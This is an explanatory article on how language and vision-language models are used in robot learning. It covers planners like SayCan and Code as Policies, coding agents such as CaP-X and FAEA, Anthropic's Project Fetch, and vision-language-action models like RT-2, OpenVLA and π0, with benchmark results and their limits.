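# Large language models in robot learning, and whether robotics will scale as language did

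## What robot learning and foundation models are

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine learns its behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. A foundation model is a large neural network trained once on very broad data and then adapted to many uses; the language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Hoffmann (2026), in the lecture *Will data solve robotics?*, says AI and robotics developed more or less separately until about 2020, meeting mainly when a robot needed a complicated plan. Researchers have since tried language models in almost every part of a robot's software, and they disagree about where such models belong and how much they will advance robotics.

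### The control loop

A robot arm on a kitchen counter, with a two-fingered gripper and a camera that covers the scene, might be told to "put the plate on the stove". *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used tasks of this kind and split them into stages. The robot has to pick out the right object, move the arm to it, line up the gripper, grasp the plate firmly, carry it and set it down. An error at any stage can make the whole attempt fail, although the robot can usually correct it.

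The robot gets through these stages by repeating a short loop. It takes in camera images, the angles of its joints and perhaps readings from force sensors. A function called the policy turns these inputs and the instruction into the next action. The robot then moves, the scene changes slightly, and the loop starts again. If *o* is what the robot senses at a given moment and *l* is the instruction, the policy π gives the action *a* = π(*o*, *l*). For a simple arm, the action is often seven numbers. Three specify where the end effector (the gripper or hand at the end of the arm) should go, three specify how it should turn, and one opens or closes the gripper.

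Arms in robot-learning experiments commonly take about 15 to 50 such commands a second. At 20 a second, a twenty-second attempt at the plate uses 400. Delays matter more for legged robots, and Berman and colleagues put the rate for real-time control of theirs at roughly 83 a second. A walking robot falls over if its policy stalls, whereas a stalled arm just leaves the plate where it is.

Many policies ease the time pressure by predicting a short run of future movements at once, called an action chunk. In one set-up in *DexJoCo* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the robot takes 30 commands a second and the policy predicts 30 at a time, so each chunk covers one second. The computer works out the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. Chunking slows the robot's reactions, because if a plate slips early in a chunk, the robot may not respond until the next chunk.

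A local controller sits below the policy. It is software on the robot that turns a command such as "two centimetres left" into motor signals. The same command does not always produce the same motion. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes a legged robot whose code for turning left mirrored its code for turning right. On the floor, the robot dragged and lost contact during the left turn because its legs had landed and loaded the body differently.

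### How a robot learns a policy

The most common method starts with demonstrations, which are recorded examples of someone doing the task. The person usually does it by teleoperation, steering the robot's arm remotely while a computer records images and the position of every joint. They may steer with a 3D mouse, a second arm that they move by hand, or a motion-capture glove. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) compares the work to puppeteering.

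Imitation learning then fits a policy to the recordings. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the training procedure compares the action the policy would have chosen at each moment of each demonstration with the one the person took, and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. Small errors can compound under this method. In the plate example, if the recordings mostly show things going right, a gripper that drifts two centimetres off course produces images unlike anything in the training data, and the policy's next action may be even worse.

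Reinforcement learning doesn't use the recordings. The robot tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Formally, it maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number usually just below one, makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is 1 when the plate rests on the stove and 0 otherwise, a robot that begins with random movements could break many plates before it receives any reward. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, gives two practical reasons for preferring imitation on real robots: nobody has to design a reward, and the robot does less risky exploring.

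Either method can run in simulation, where a physics program computes what a virtual arm and a virtual plate would do. This avoids the expense of real plates and lets a researcher repeat the same scene exactly. Goldberg objects that simulation works well for flying and walking robots but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects, where the outcome depends on friction and tiny deformations at the point of contact. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

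A policy runs on an embodiment, a particular robot body with its own joints, sensors and hands. Researchers used to train a separate policy for each robot and task. *Octo* (2024) notes that this took a lot of data collection each time and produced policies that seldom handled anything new. Most work on foundation models in robotics aims instead for a "generalist" policy, a single model that handles many tasks and sometimes many bodies.

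### What pretraining did for language

A language model learns from unlabeled text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. Over billions of tokens, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Predicting the next word of a recipe or a repair manual well takes some knowledge of cooking or machinery, so the model learns a lot besides grammar. Developers call this stage pretraining because shorter rounds of training for particular uses come afterwards.

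A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Another network converts each image into a form the language model can use alongside words, and training on images paired with text teaches the combined model to answer questions about what is in view. Given an image of a kitchen, it can identify the plate and report whether the stove is clear. But it answers in text, and ordinary pretraining contains no motor commands, so getting actions from it takes further training or some other link to the robot.

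The hope that robots will improve with scale comes largely from what happened when language models grew. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models on a collection of 20 million web documents and measured their prediction error. The error fell along smooth curves as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Each doubling of model size cut the error by about 5 per cent, and larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of error. Laboratories can use such curves to predict from small training runs roughly how well a large one will perform. The curves are empirical patterns rather than laws of nature, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats them as local fits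 to experiments, with slopes that differ from one regime to another.

Foundation models appeal to roboticists, according to Hoffmann, because the world is too varied for anyone to engineer one behaviour at a time. A model could instead learn broadly first and then be adapted with little effort to a new kitchen or a new arm. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (Fu, 2026), a Berkeley doctoral thesis, says this had not happened by spring 2026 and attributes the delay to the cost of robot data.

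### Why there is no internet of robot actions

Language models were trained on text that people had written for one another and that was already stored on the web. Someone who puts a plate on a stove leaves no such record. Even a video shows the hand only from outside, without the joint angles, grip force or motor commands that a robot would need to do the same.

Goldberg estimates, using a rough conversion of words and images into human time, that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view what a large vision-language model trains on. The largest teleoperated robot dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year. Industrial robots work around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, and most of it would show the same weld or spot of paint. Purpose-made datasets also grow slowly. For the real-robot half of the benchmark in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues,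 2026), four operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks, which came to just under 18 hours.

Pooling everyone's recordings helps less than pooling text does, because the effect of an action depends on the robot's body, whereas an English sentence is the same on any computer. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recordings on 22 kinds of robot, and converted the actions for its models into the seven-number format. Even then, the numbers stood for positions in some datasets and speeds in others, and the coordinate frames were not aligned, so the same seven numbers could move two robots in quite different directions. More elaborate bodies do not fit the format. The single arm and many-fingered hand in DexJoCo take 22 numbers per action, and a pair of them takes 44.

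### The benchmarks

Researchers compare policies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring. A trial, or episode, is one time-limited attempt at a task from one starting arrangement, and the success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task. A few benchmarks, mostly simulated, are used very often in this field.

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is the most widely used simulation benchmark. Its 130 tabletop and kitchen tasks were built to study how a robot keeps learning new tasks over time, and each comes with 50 teleoperated demonstrations. One group of ten tasks varies the positions of objects, another the objects themselves, and a third the goal. The other hundred tasks mix all three kinds of variation, and ten of them are long tasks. The simulator checks for success using a logical condition, such as On(plate, stove).

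Scores on the LIBERO benchmark have become hard to interpret. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with objects nudged slightly. The paper's modified version of the benchmark changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the background. Policies from 2024 and 2025 that scored above 90 per cent on the original fell to zero under some of these changes. One reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there. Newer policies do better, but the 45.1 per cent that *ScaleVLA* (2026) reports on LIBERO-PRO is still far below the usual LIBERO score. LIBERO-PRO may also have faults. *RageVLA* (2026) cites two user reports, one asking whether the changed-task test contains a bug and the other stating that reworded instructions never reach the policy. If the second report is right, a good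 score on rewording isn't evidence that a policy understands language.

RoboCasa is a set of simulated kitchens. *RoboCasa* (Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues, 2024) began with 100 tasks, and *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) extended the set to 365 tasks and 2,500 kitchens. "Atomic" tasks need one skill, such as opening a drawer, while "composite" tasks combine several, up to packing two identical lunches in fifteen steps. After training on 300 tasks at once, the best of four policies completed 43 per cent of atomic trials but 4.4 per cent of trials on composite tasks it had not trained on.

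RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with separate tests of generalisation, memory, precision, long sequences and unfamiliar instructions. It also has 18 real-world tasks, which run on three models of robot. DexJoCo has 11 simulated tasks that require fingers, such as hammering a nail and unlocking a tablet.

| Benchmark | Trials per task | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
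| LIBERO | 50 | Every goal condition is true |
| LIBERO-PRO | 50 | As in LIBERO, after a change to the scene, instruction or task |
| RoboCasa | 50 in the 2024 version, 30 in RoboCasa365 | The robot meets the task's condition before time runs out |
| RoboDojo | 50 simulated or 10 real | The robot completes the task; a separate score gives credit for partial progress |
| DexJoCo | 50 for each of three random seeds | All conditions on order, position, joints and contact hold at once |

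With ten trials on a real robot, one lucky grasp raises a policy's success rate by ten percentage points, so a small difference between two policies may be due to chance.

### Two questions and five answers

Some industry leaders have few doubts that robotics will follow the course of language models. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA expect humanoid robots to perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years. Many roboticists disagree. There are also at least five positions on what robotics should take from language models.

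- A language model should plan, breaking "put the plate on the stove" into steps, and leave the movements to separate controllers.
- A vision-language model should become the core of the controller, through further training on robot demonstrations.
- Robots need pretraining of their own on video and physical data, because text and still pictures carry too little about how things move.
- A general-purpose model can control the robot directly, with no robot training, using it as a tool much as it uses a web search or a calculator, a prospect that Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, likens to puppeteering.
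- Scale alone will not be enough, and robots will need conventional engineering alongside the learned parts if they are to work reliably.

Several of these views could be true at once. Goldberg, who holds the last of them and co-founded a company that sells package-sorting robots, accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose machines. He disputes the predicted dates and the idea that the data will arrive before useful robots are at work collecting it.

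## The view that language models should plan and leave movement to other controllers

Text describes the steps of most household tasks much better than the movements they require. Researchers who favour this approach therefore use a language model to choose and order the steps, and leave the movement to a controller that engineers have programmed or trained on robot data.

Another reason to leave movement to other controllers is that a large language model can take seconds to answer, which is too slow for the control loop. The arrangement should also be easy to improve. A laboratory needs robot data only for short skills that many tasks share, and when a better language model comes out, it can replace the old one without new demonstrations.

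### Scoring the skills a robot has

A language model with no information about a particular kitchen can give sensible advice that a robot cannot follow. If someone reports a spilled drink, the model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with SayCan, a system developed at Google. The robot had wheels, one arm and a set of short learned skills, each labeled in plain English, such as "pick up the sponge". Software computes the probability that the language model assigns to each label as the next line of an answer to the user's request, rather than having the model write a free-form plan.

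A second number comes from a value function, a learned function that estimates from the camera image whether a skill would work right now. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the skill succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the expected reward is simply the probability of success. The robot then runs the skill *k* with the highest value of

p(*k* | *l*) × p(success | *o*, *k*)

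where *l* is the instruction together with the steps already taken, and *o* is what the robot senses. Multiplying makes sense if a skill that fails contributes nothing, and a skill that succeeds contributes only when it was the right one to choose.

Suppose the instruction is "put the plate on the stove", the plate is out of view, and the robot has three skills. The numbers here are invented.

| Skill | Useful next step (language model) | Would succeed now (value function) | Product |
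|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the plate | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Find the plate | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the stove | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model scores "pick up the plate" higher than "find the plate", but the robot can't pick up something it can't see, so "find the plate" has the highest product and the robot does that first. Once the robot has found the plate, the software adds that step to the text and computes both columns again. "Pick up the plate" might now score 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. The loop ends when "done" gets the highest score.

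Ahn and colleagues tested their robot on 101 instructions. In a replica of an office kitchen, human raters accepted 84 per cent of the plans, and the robot completed 74 per cent of the instructions. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 per cent. Without the value function, the share of acceptable plans in the replica fell to 67 per cent. It fell further, from 64 to 18 per cent, on instructions whose correct plan depended on the robot's current situation, such as whether it was already holding the can. When the team removed the language model and gave whole instructions directly to the trained policy, the robot completed none of them.

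The experiment also supports the claim that these systems are easy to upgrade. With the skills unchanged, replacing an older language model with a larger one from Google raised the completion rate from 61 to 74 per cent.

### Telling the planner what happened

SayCan has no explicit way to retry a failed step. If a plate slips out of the gripper, the text still lists "pick up the plate" as a finished step. The value functions offer some protection, since "put down the plate" should score low when the gripper is empty, but the language model gets no signal that the last step failed.

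*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) fixed this by adding feedback to the model's input after every step. The feedback can include whether the skill succeeded and which objects are in view. The model can also output a question for a person to answer. In one trial, the robot failed to lift a purple block that the researchers had made too heavy. After a hint about the weight, the model proposed looking for a lighter block.

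In tests on a real tabletop, the researchers added noise to the arm's movements so that it would often miss. The robot finished 20 per cent of the tasks when the model received only one description of the scene at the start, and 90 per cent when it received both success reports and updated object lists. In the kitchen tests, where people sometimes interfered on purpose, the overall success rate rose from SayCan's 30.8 per cent to 60.4 per cent. Part of that gain depended on a human who supplied the object descriptions. Despite the feedback, the planner sometimes proposed skills for objects that weren't there.

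### From lists to programs and maps

A list of skills runs out quickly. "Move the plate a bit to the left" needs a skill of its own, and so does "stop when you see the stove". Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had the language model write a short program instead. They gave it the names of some perception functions, which report where things are, and some control functions, which move the robot, along with a few examples of instructions and matching code. For the plate, the model might write something like this:

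```
while not holding("plate"):
    open_gripper()
    move_gripper(position_of("plate"))
    close_gripper()
x, y, z = position_of("stove")
move_gripper([x - 0.1, y, z + 0.05])
open_gripper()
```

The program's loop retries a failed grasp, and its arithmetic places the plate ten centimetres to one side of the stove's centre. A planner restricted to fixed labels could do neither unless someone had built those behaviours into its skills. If the program calls a function that does not exist, the software prompts the model to write it.

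Liang and colleagues compared programs written by a language model with a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, using simulated tasks with coloured blocks and bowls. On spatial tasks from the policy's training set, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time and the programs 89 per cent. On unfamiliar spatial instructions with unfamiliar objects or positions, the policy's success rate fell to almost zero, while the programs succeeded 62 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that language models handle new instructions well, but it provides little evidence about movement, because ready-made functions did the picking and placing.

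In *VoxPoser*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove most of those ready-made movements. They thought it impractical for a language model to write motor commands as text, though researchers have since tried it. Instead, their model writes a program that marks up a three-dimensional map of the scene, and a conventional motion planner uses the map to find a path.

If the instruction is to open the top drawer and watch out for a vase, the program calls an object detector to locate the handle and the vase. It then divides the space in front of the robot into a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells and gives each cell a value *V*, which is high near the handle and low near the vase. The planner looks for a path through positions *p*₁, *p*₂, … that makes Σ *V*(*p*ⱼ) large while limiting the robot's effort. Other maps set the gripper's angle and speed, and when it closes. Five times a second,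 the robot takes the first step along the path and the planner computes a new path from the latest image. The language model doesn't have to run again during this loop, because its program stays the same until the next stage of the task.

On five real-world tasks with ten trials each, VoxPoser succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for a language model that chose settings for simple ready-made movements. When people moved objects during the trial, VoxPoser's success rate fell to 70 per cent and the other system's fell to zero. Most of VoxPoser's remaining errors on the real robot came from perception. The detector was sensitive to how an object was positioned and had particular trouble detecting parts of objects.

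### A slow model and a fast one

By 2025, the controller that produced the movement was often a large neural network itself. In *Hi Robot* (2025), a vision-language model takes in the scene and the user's request and issues short commands in words. A vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a vision-language model trained to output robot actions, turns each command into movement. The VLA can respond to far more phrases than SayCan's fixed list allowed, but only if they resemble those in its training data.

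However, a verbal instruction such as "Pick up the plate" leaves out details that matter for the movement, such as which edge is free and how close the glass beside it is. *Helix*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, uses numbers instead of words to connect its two models. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters condenses the images, the robot's posture and the spoken or typed command into a single list of numbers, which a smaller network uses to produce the movements. According to VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, a page on an engineering school's teaching site, the smaller network has 80 million parameters and sends 200 commands a second to the arms, torso, head and fingers, while the large model updates its numbers seven to nine times a second. The smaller network therefore sends roughly 25 commands for each update from the large model.

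Helix's list of numbers carries more detail than a SayCan plan but is harder to interpret. An engineer can read a SayCan plan and see which step was wrong, but can't do the same with the numbers. Figure AI also calls the whole system a VLA, and its division of labour is hard to distinguish from the view that a vision-language model should be part of the controller.

Figure AI extended the design to the legs in 2026. Its *Introducing Helix 02* presents a robot that unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes without help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* counts 61 consecutive actions, including closing a drawer with a hip. One successful run doesn't establish how often the robot could repeat the task.

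### Coding agents take over the programming

The early programs relied on functions that people had designed with the tasks in mind. One function in *Code as Policies* puts one named object on another, which is most of what a block-stacking test requires. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much of the programs' success was due to such functions.

The paper tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms, with 100 trials per task in each condition. In the easiest condition, the models had convenient functions and exact object positions. In the hardest, they had only the basic tools that robot programmers use, such as one that outlines an object in an image and one that calculates joint angles for a desired hand position. Average success fell at every step from the easiest condition to the hardest. With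 basic tools and a single attempt, no model matched programs written by seven of the paper's authors, which succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time on average.

The models did much better when given several turns, but adding raw camera images to the conversation made results worse than providing only error messages and printed output. Results improved when a separate vision-language model described in words what had changed since the last attempt. Fu and colleagues built these findings into an agent called CaP-Agent0. At each turn it drafts nine candidate solutions, combines them into one program and runs it. It also draws on nine helper functions that a language model extracted from earlier successful runs. Using only basic tools, it matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. The comparison slightly favors the agent because it could look at the result and try again within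 a trial, whereas the human programs ran once.

Neither CaP-Agent0 nor π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, is close to dependable on LIBERO-PRO, the altered version of the LIBERO benchmark. CaP-Agent0's average scores on the six groups of tests ranged from 12 to 26 per cent. When objects had swapped places, π0.5 did slightly better, averaging 25 per cent against CaP-Agent0's 20. When the instruction named a different object, π0.5 scored close to zero and CaP-Agent0 averaged 16 per cent. The possible bug in that test makes π0.5's score less certain, but the agent's lead fits what Liang and colleagues found in 2022.

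A language model can also get better at writing robot code with practice. Fu and colleagues trained a small open model by reinforcement learning in simulation, rewarding programs that worked. Its success rate at stacking cubes rose from 4 to 44 per cent in simulation, and from 12 to 76 per cent on a real arm over 25 trials. The skill transferred well to the real robot because the model had learned how to combine functions, and the functions were the same as in simulation.

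In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) used an off-the-shelf coding agent with almost no adaptation. Their system, FAEA, runs Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's software for programming work. The agent reads the simulator's documentation, writes a script, runs it, and revises it based on the result. In one task, the script kept failing to lift a bowl. The agent compared the bowl's coordinates before and after, worked out that the gripper was pushing the bowl away as it approached, and changed the script so that the gripper came straight down.

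FAEA solved 84.9 per cent of 120 LIBERO tasks without any demonstrations, but the simulator gave the agent the exact position of every object, which no camera provides, and told it whether each attempt had succeeded. The agent could also keep trying for as long as it judged further attempts worthwhile. Its score is the share of tasks for which it eventually found a working script, whereas an ordinary LIBERO score is the share of single attempts that succeed from camera images. With a cap of ten attempts, it solved 70.6 per cent of the tasks. Finding a script took between 2 and 25 minutes on average, depending on the type of task, and Tsui and colleagues recommend FAEA as a planning layer or a source of simulated training data rather than a real-time controller.

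### Project Fetch

Two experiments at Anthropic tested the same idea on a real robot that the participants had never programmed. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a day in August 2025 when eight employees with little robotics experience were randomly split into two teams of four, each with a four-legged robot and a beach ball. The teams had to connect a computer to the robot, read data from its camera and laser scanner, write a program to steer it, and finally make it find and bring back the ball on its own. Only one team could use Claude.

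The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both completed, Claude's team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the hardware, where the other team believed wrong information online, discarded the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Claude's team came close to the final goal: its robot could find the ball and push it around but couldn't bring it back. The study, with two teams working for one day, was too small to measure the benefit reliably.

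The organisers had checked beforehand whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the work alone, but it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test with Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch*. A researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds over three runs, compared with 181 minutes for Claude's team and 361 for the other. The model was about 19 times faster than Claude's team and used roughly a tenth as much code.

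The model still could not fetch the ball. Its program walked the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but with too little control to get it there. The robot was capable of the task, since people with a handheld controller had nudged the ball home after some practice, and one researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it automatically. Ilie and colleagues think the difficulty lies in making rapid corrections, which means noticing that the ball has drifted, relating the drift to the last command and adjusting the next one. They expect current models could manage it with more time and better supporting software.

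### When the skill is missing

A plan works only if the robot has the skills to carry it out. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan, the planner needed only the new labels, their value functions and an example in the prompt. Over 21 requests, every plan was correct, but the robot carried out only a third of them. A better language model could not have raised that figure. The team named the range and ability of the skills as the system's main bottleneck, and Huang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about *Inner Monologue*.

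Supporters of the division can reply that the skills were too large. If the robot offers small, general functions, the language model can assemble whatever skill is missing. This reply has become much stronger since 2022. *CaP-X* shows that programs built from small functions perform worse because they can fail at more points, but that retries and feedback recover much of the loss on simple tabletop tasks.

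This approach works less well where the outcome depends on contact. In simulation, VoxPoser opened a door in 6.7 per cent of attempts and a fridge in 18.3 per cent. The paths it planned were sensible, but following them was not enough. When the system practised near those paths, success rose to 88 per cent for the door and 92 per cent for the fridge in less than three minutes. Without the planned paths, it did not finish learning within twelve hours. The language model's knowledge made learning much faster, but the robot still had to learn through practice how the door and fridge responded.

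FAEA had similar trouble inserting a peg into a hole. It failed on all five starting arrangements, even with exact positions and unlimited attempts. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations, also given exact positions, succeeded 38 per cent of the time. Tsui and colleagues attribute the failure to timing, since the agent takes seconds to decide what to do, while precise insertion requires corrections within milliseconds.

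According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, *CaP-X* proposes a hybrid in which coding agents handle task logic and error recovery, and VLAs handle fine movement. This is a reasonable way to split the work on the evidence so far, but it brings back the need to collect demonstrations to teach the VLA to move, which planning was supposed to reduce.

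## The view that a vision-language model should be trained into the robot's controller

A planner like SayCan's can draw on what people have written online about plates, but the skill that picks one up is learned from robot data alone. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) objected in *RT-2* that such controllers don't benefit from the large model's knowledge. They instead continued training a vision-language model on robot demonstrations, turning it into a vision-language-action model (VLA).

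To put the plate on the stove, a robot's policy must recognise both objects, connect them with the words in the instruction, and move the arm. The case for a VLA is that a vision-language model can already do the first two, so robot data should only have to teach movement. Chebotar and Yu (2023), who worked on RT-2 at Google DeepMind, argue that without that existing ability, robots would need first-hand data about every object and situation they might meet.

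Google's *Speaking robot*, a post introducing RT-2, uses trash as an example. A bag of chips becomes trash once someone has eaten the chips. A robot would need many demonstrations to learn that distinction, but a model trained on web pages and pictures has already learned it.

### Turning movements into tokens

A vision-language model outputs tokens, but a robot arm needs numbers, so Brohan and colleagues wrote the numbers as text. Each RT-2 action consists of the usual seven numbers for an arm and a signal that the attempt is over. The software divides the range of each of the seven numbers into 256 equal bins and replaces the exact value with its bin number.

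Suppose the gripper can shift by up to five centimetres left or right in one step. Each bin is then about 0.4 millimetres wide, and a shift of two centimetres to the right falls into bin 179, counting from zero at the far left. A complete action is a string such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255".

The model also needs a token for each bin. PaLI-X, one of the two vision-language models the team adapted, already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. The other, PaLM-E, did not, so the team reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to the bins.

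Training then works like ordinary question answering. The model receives a camera image and a question about what the robot should do to carry out the instruction, and it learns to predict the tokens for the demonstrated action. This is behavioural cloning, with the same next-token objective that trained the language model. When the robot is running, the software restricts the model's output to action tokens, converts those tokens back into a movement, and sends the next image.

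Thirteen robots had recorded the demonstrations over 17 months in an office kitchen for RT-1, an earlier policy with 35 million parameters. Brohan and colleagues mixed them with web images, captions and questions from the vision-language models' original training, to keep the models from losing what they had already learned as they were trained to control a robot. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two-thirds for PaLM-E.

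### What RT-2 gained from the web

The team ran about 6,000 trials on real robots. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLM-E (12 billion parameters) | RT-2 from PaLI-X (55 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the training data | 92 | 93 | 91 |
| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places | 32 | 62 | 62 |
| Instructions that need web knowledge | 17 | 40 | 60 |

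The large models did no better than RT-1 on familiar tasks but succeeded about twice as often in unfamiliar settings. The last row includes requests that no demonstration had covered, such as moving a banana near the sum of two plus one and taking a can to a picture of Taylor Swift.

RT-1 is much smaller than RT-2, so the table mixes the effect of pretraining with the effect of size. Brohan and colleagues tried to separate the two using a version of RT-2 with 5 billion parameters. When they trained it from scratch on robot data, its success rate in the unfamiliar settings averaged 9 per cent. Starting from pretrained weights raised this to 42 per cent, and adding web data to the robot data raised it to 44 per cent.

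The score of 9 per cent probably exaggerates the value of pretraining, since a network that size is far too large for demonstrations from one kitchen. RT-1, which was small enough for the data, scored 32 per cent on the same tests, so 32 against 44 is a fairer comparison. Mixing in web data mattered more for the 55-billion-parameter model, where it raised the average from 52 to 62 per cent.

RT-2 learned no new movements from the web. Google's post says the model has some idea of how to throw trash away without being trained to do it, but that is picking and placing with an unfamiliar destination. The model did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding a towel, and grasping objects by the handle. In a separate set-up, where the task was to push objects around a table, it reached the correct pen but let it roll off the edge. These failures fit the original argument, which did not include the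 claim that web data would teach a robot to move.

The largest RT-2 was also slow. It ran on a cluster of processors in the cloud and sent the robot one to three commands a second, while the 5-billion-parameter version sent about five.

### OpenVLA and the cost of one token at a time

Other laboratories could not download RT-2, but *OpenVLA* (2024) gave them a 7-billion-parameter model that they could run and modify. It combines the Llama 2 language model with a 600-million-parameter visual encoder, and its developers trained it on 970,000 demonstrations from the Open X-Embodiment collection. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), it matched RT-2-X, a version of RT-2 trained on the same collection.

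OpenVLA turns actions into tokens in nearly the same way as RT-2. As *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains, the 256 bins cover the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. A few extreme movements therefore can't widen the bins. The model takes one camera image and the instruction, and outputs one action.

Both models produce tokens one at a time, and each token needs a pass through a very large network. An arm that takes 50 commands a second, with seven numbers in each, needs 350 tokens for one second of movement. A two-armed robot needs twice as many. The bins also round every value, which matters for fine work.

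Later researchers shortened the strings. FAST, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, treats each part of an action chunk as a curve over time and describes the curve as a sum of waves, much as JPEG does with images. A smooth movement needs only a few waves. FAST rounds their strengths and merges common combinations into single tokens.

Even so, *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model using FAST took about 750 milliseconds to predict one second of movement on a powerful desktop graphics card. By the time the robot starts to move, the scene may no longer match the image the model used.

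*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaced the layer that chose action tokens in OpenVLA with a small network that outputs actions directly as numbers. According to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the modified model, OpenVLA-OFT, also predicts a chunk of actions instead of a single one and computes the whole chunk in parallel.

### How π0 generates an action chunk

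Predicting numbers directly can fail when there is more than one good way to move. Suppose a glass stands between the gripper and the plate, and half the demonstrations go around it on the left and half on the right. A network that minimises its average squared error will predict the average of the two paths, which goes straight into the glass. Predicting tokens avoids this because the model can give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each and then pick one.

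Flow matching can also choose between the two paths, and it outputs exact numbers. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used it in the first general-purpose policy from Physical Intelligence, a company that wants to build a model that can control any robot. The policy turns a chunk of random numbers into a chunk of actions in a few small steps.

During training, the software takes a correct action *A* from a demonstration and a random number ε, and blends them:

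*A*_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τ*A*

When τ is 0, the result is pure noise, and when τ is 1, it is the correct action. As τ rises from 0 to 1, the blend moves at the constant velocity *A* − ε. The network sees the blended action, the value of τ, the camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and it has to predict that velocity. Its training error is the squared difference between the velocity it predicts, *v*, and the true one:

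‖*v*(*A*_τ, *o*, *l*, τ) − (*A* − ε)‖²

Black and colleagues write the target velocity as ε − *A*, but their rule for generating actions only works with the opposite sign, *A* − ε.

When the robot is running, there is no correct action to blend in. The policy draws a random ε, asks the network for the velocity, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. Take a single number, such as how far to move the gripper sideways, and suppose that the right answer is 0.8 and the random start is −0.4. The velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. With four equal steps, each one adds a quarter of that, or 0.3, and the value goes

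−0.4 → −0.1 → 0.2 → 0.5 → 0.8

In the example with the glass, let the two correct answers be −0.8 for left and 0.8 for right. At the start, either answer is still possible, so the network predicts a velocity towards the middle. As the steps continue, the value leans more and more to one side, and the predicted velocity shifts towards the answer on that side. With a well-trained network, a random start below zero ends near −0.8 and one above zero ends near 0.8, so the robot passes the glass on one side or the other.

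The path from random noise to the robot's actions is straight only when there is one possible answer, so π0 follows it in ten steps instead of one. It generates 50 future actions at once, a one-second chunk for a robot that takes 50 commands a second.

Running a large model ten times per chunk would take too long, so Black and colleagues split the network in two. The backbone is PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, and the "action expert" is a 300-million-parameter network that they trained from scratch. The backbone processes the images and the instruction once, and the action expert uses the stored results at each of the ten steps. Driess and colleagues put π0's control rate at 10 predictions a second.

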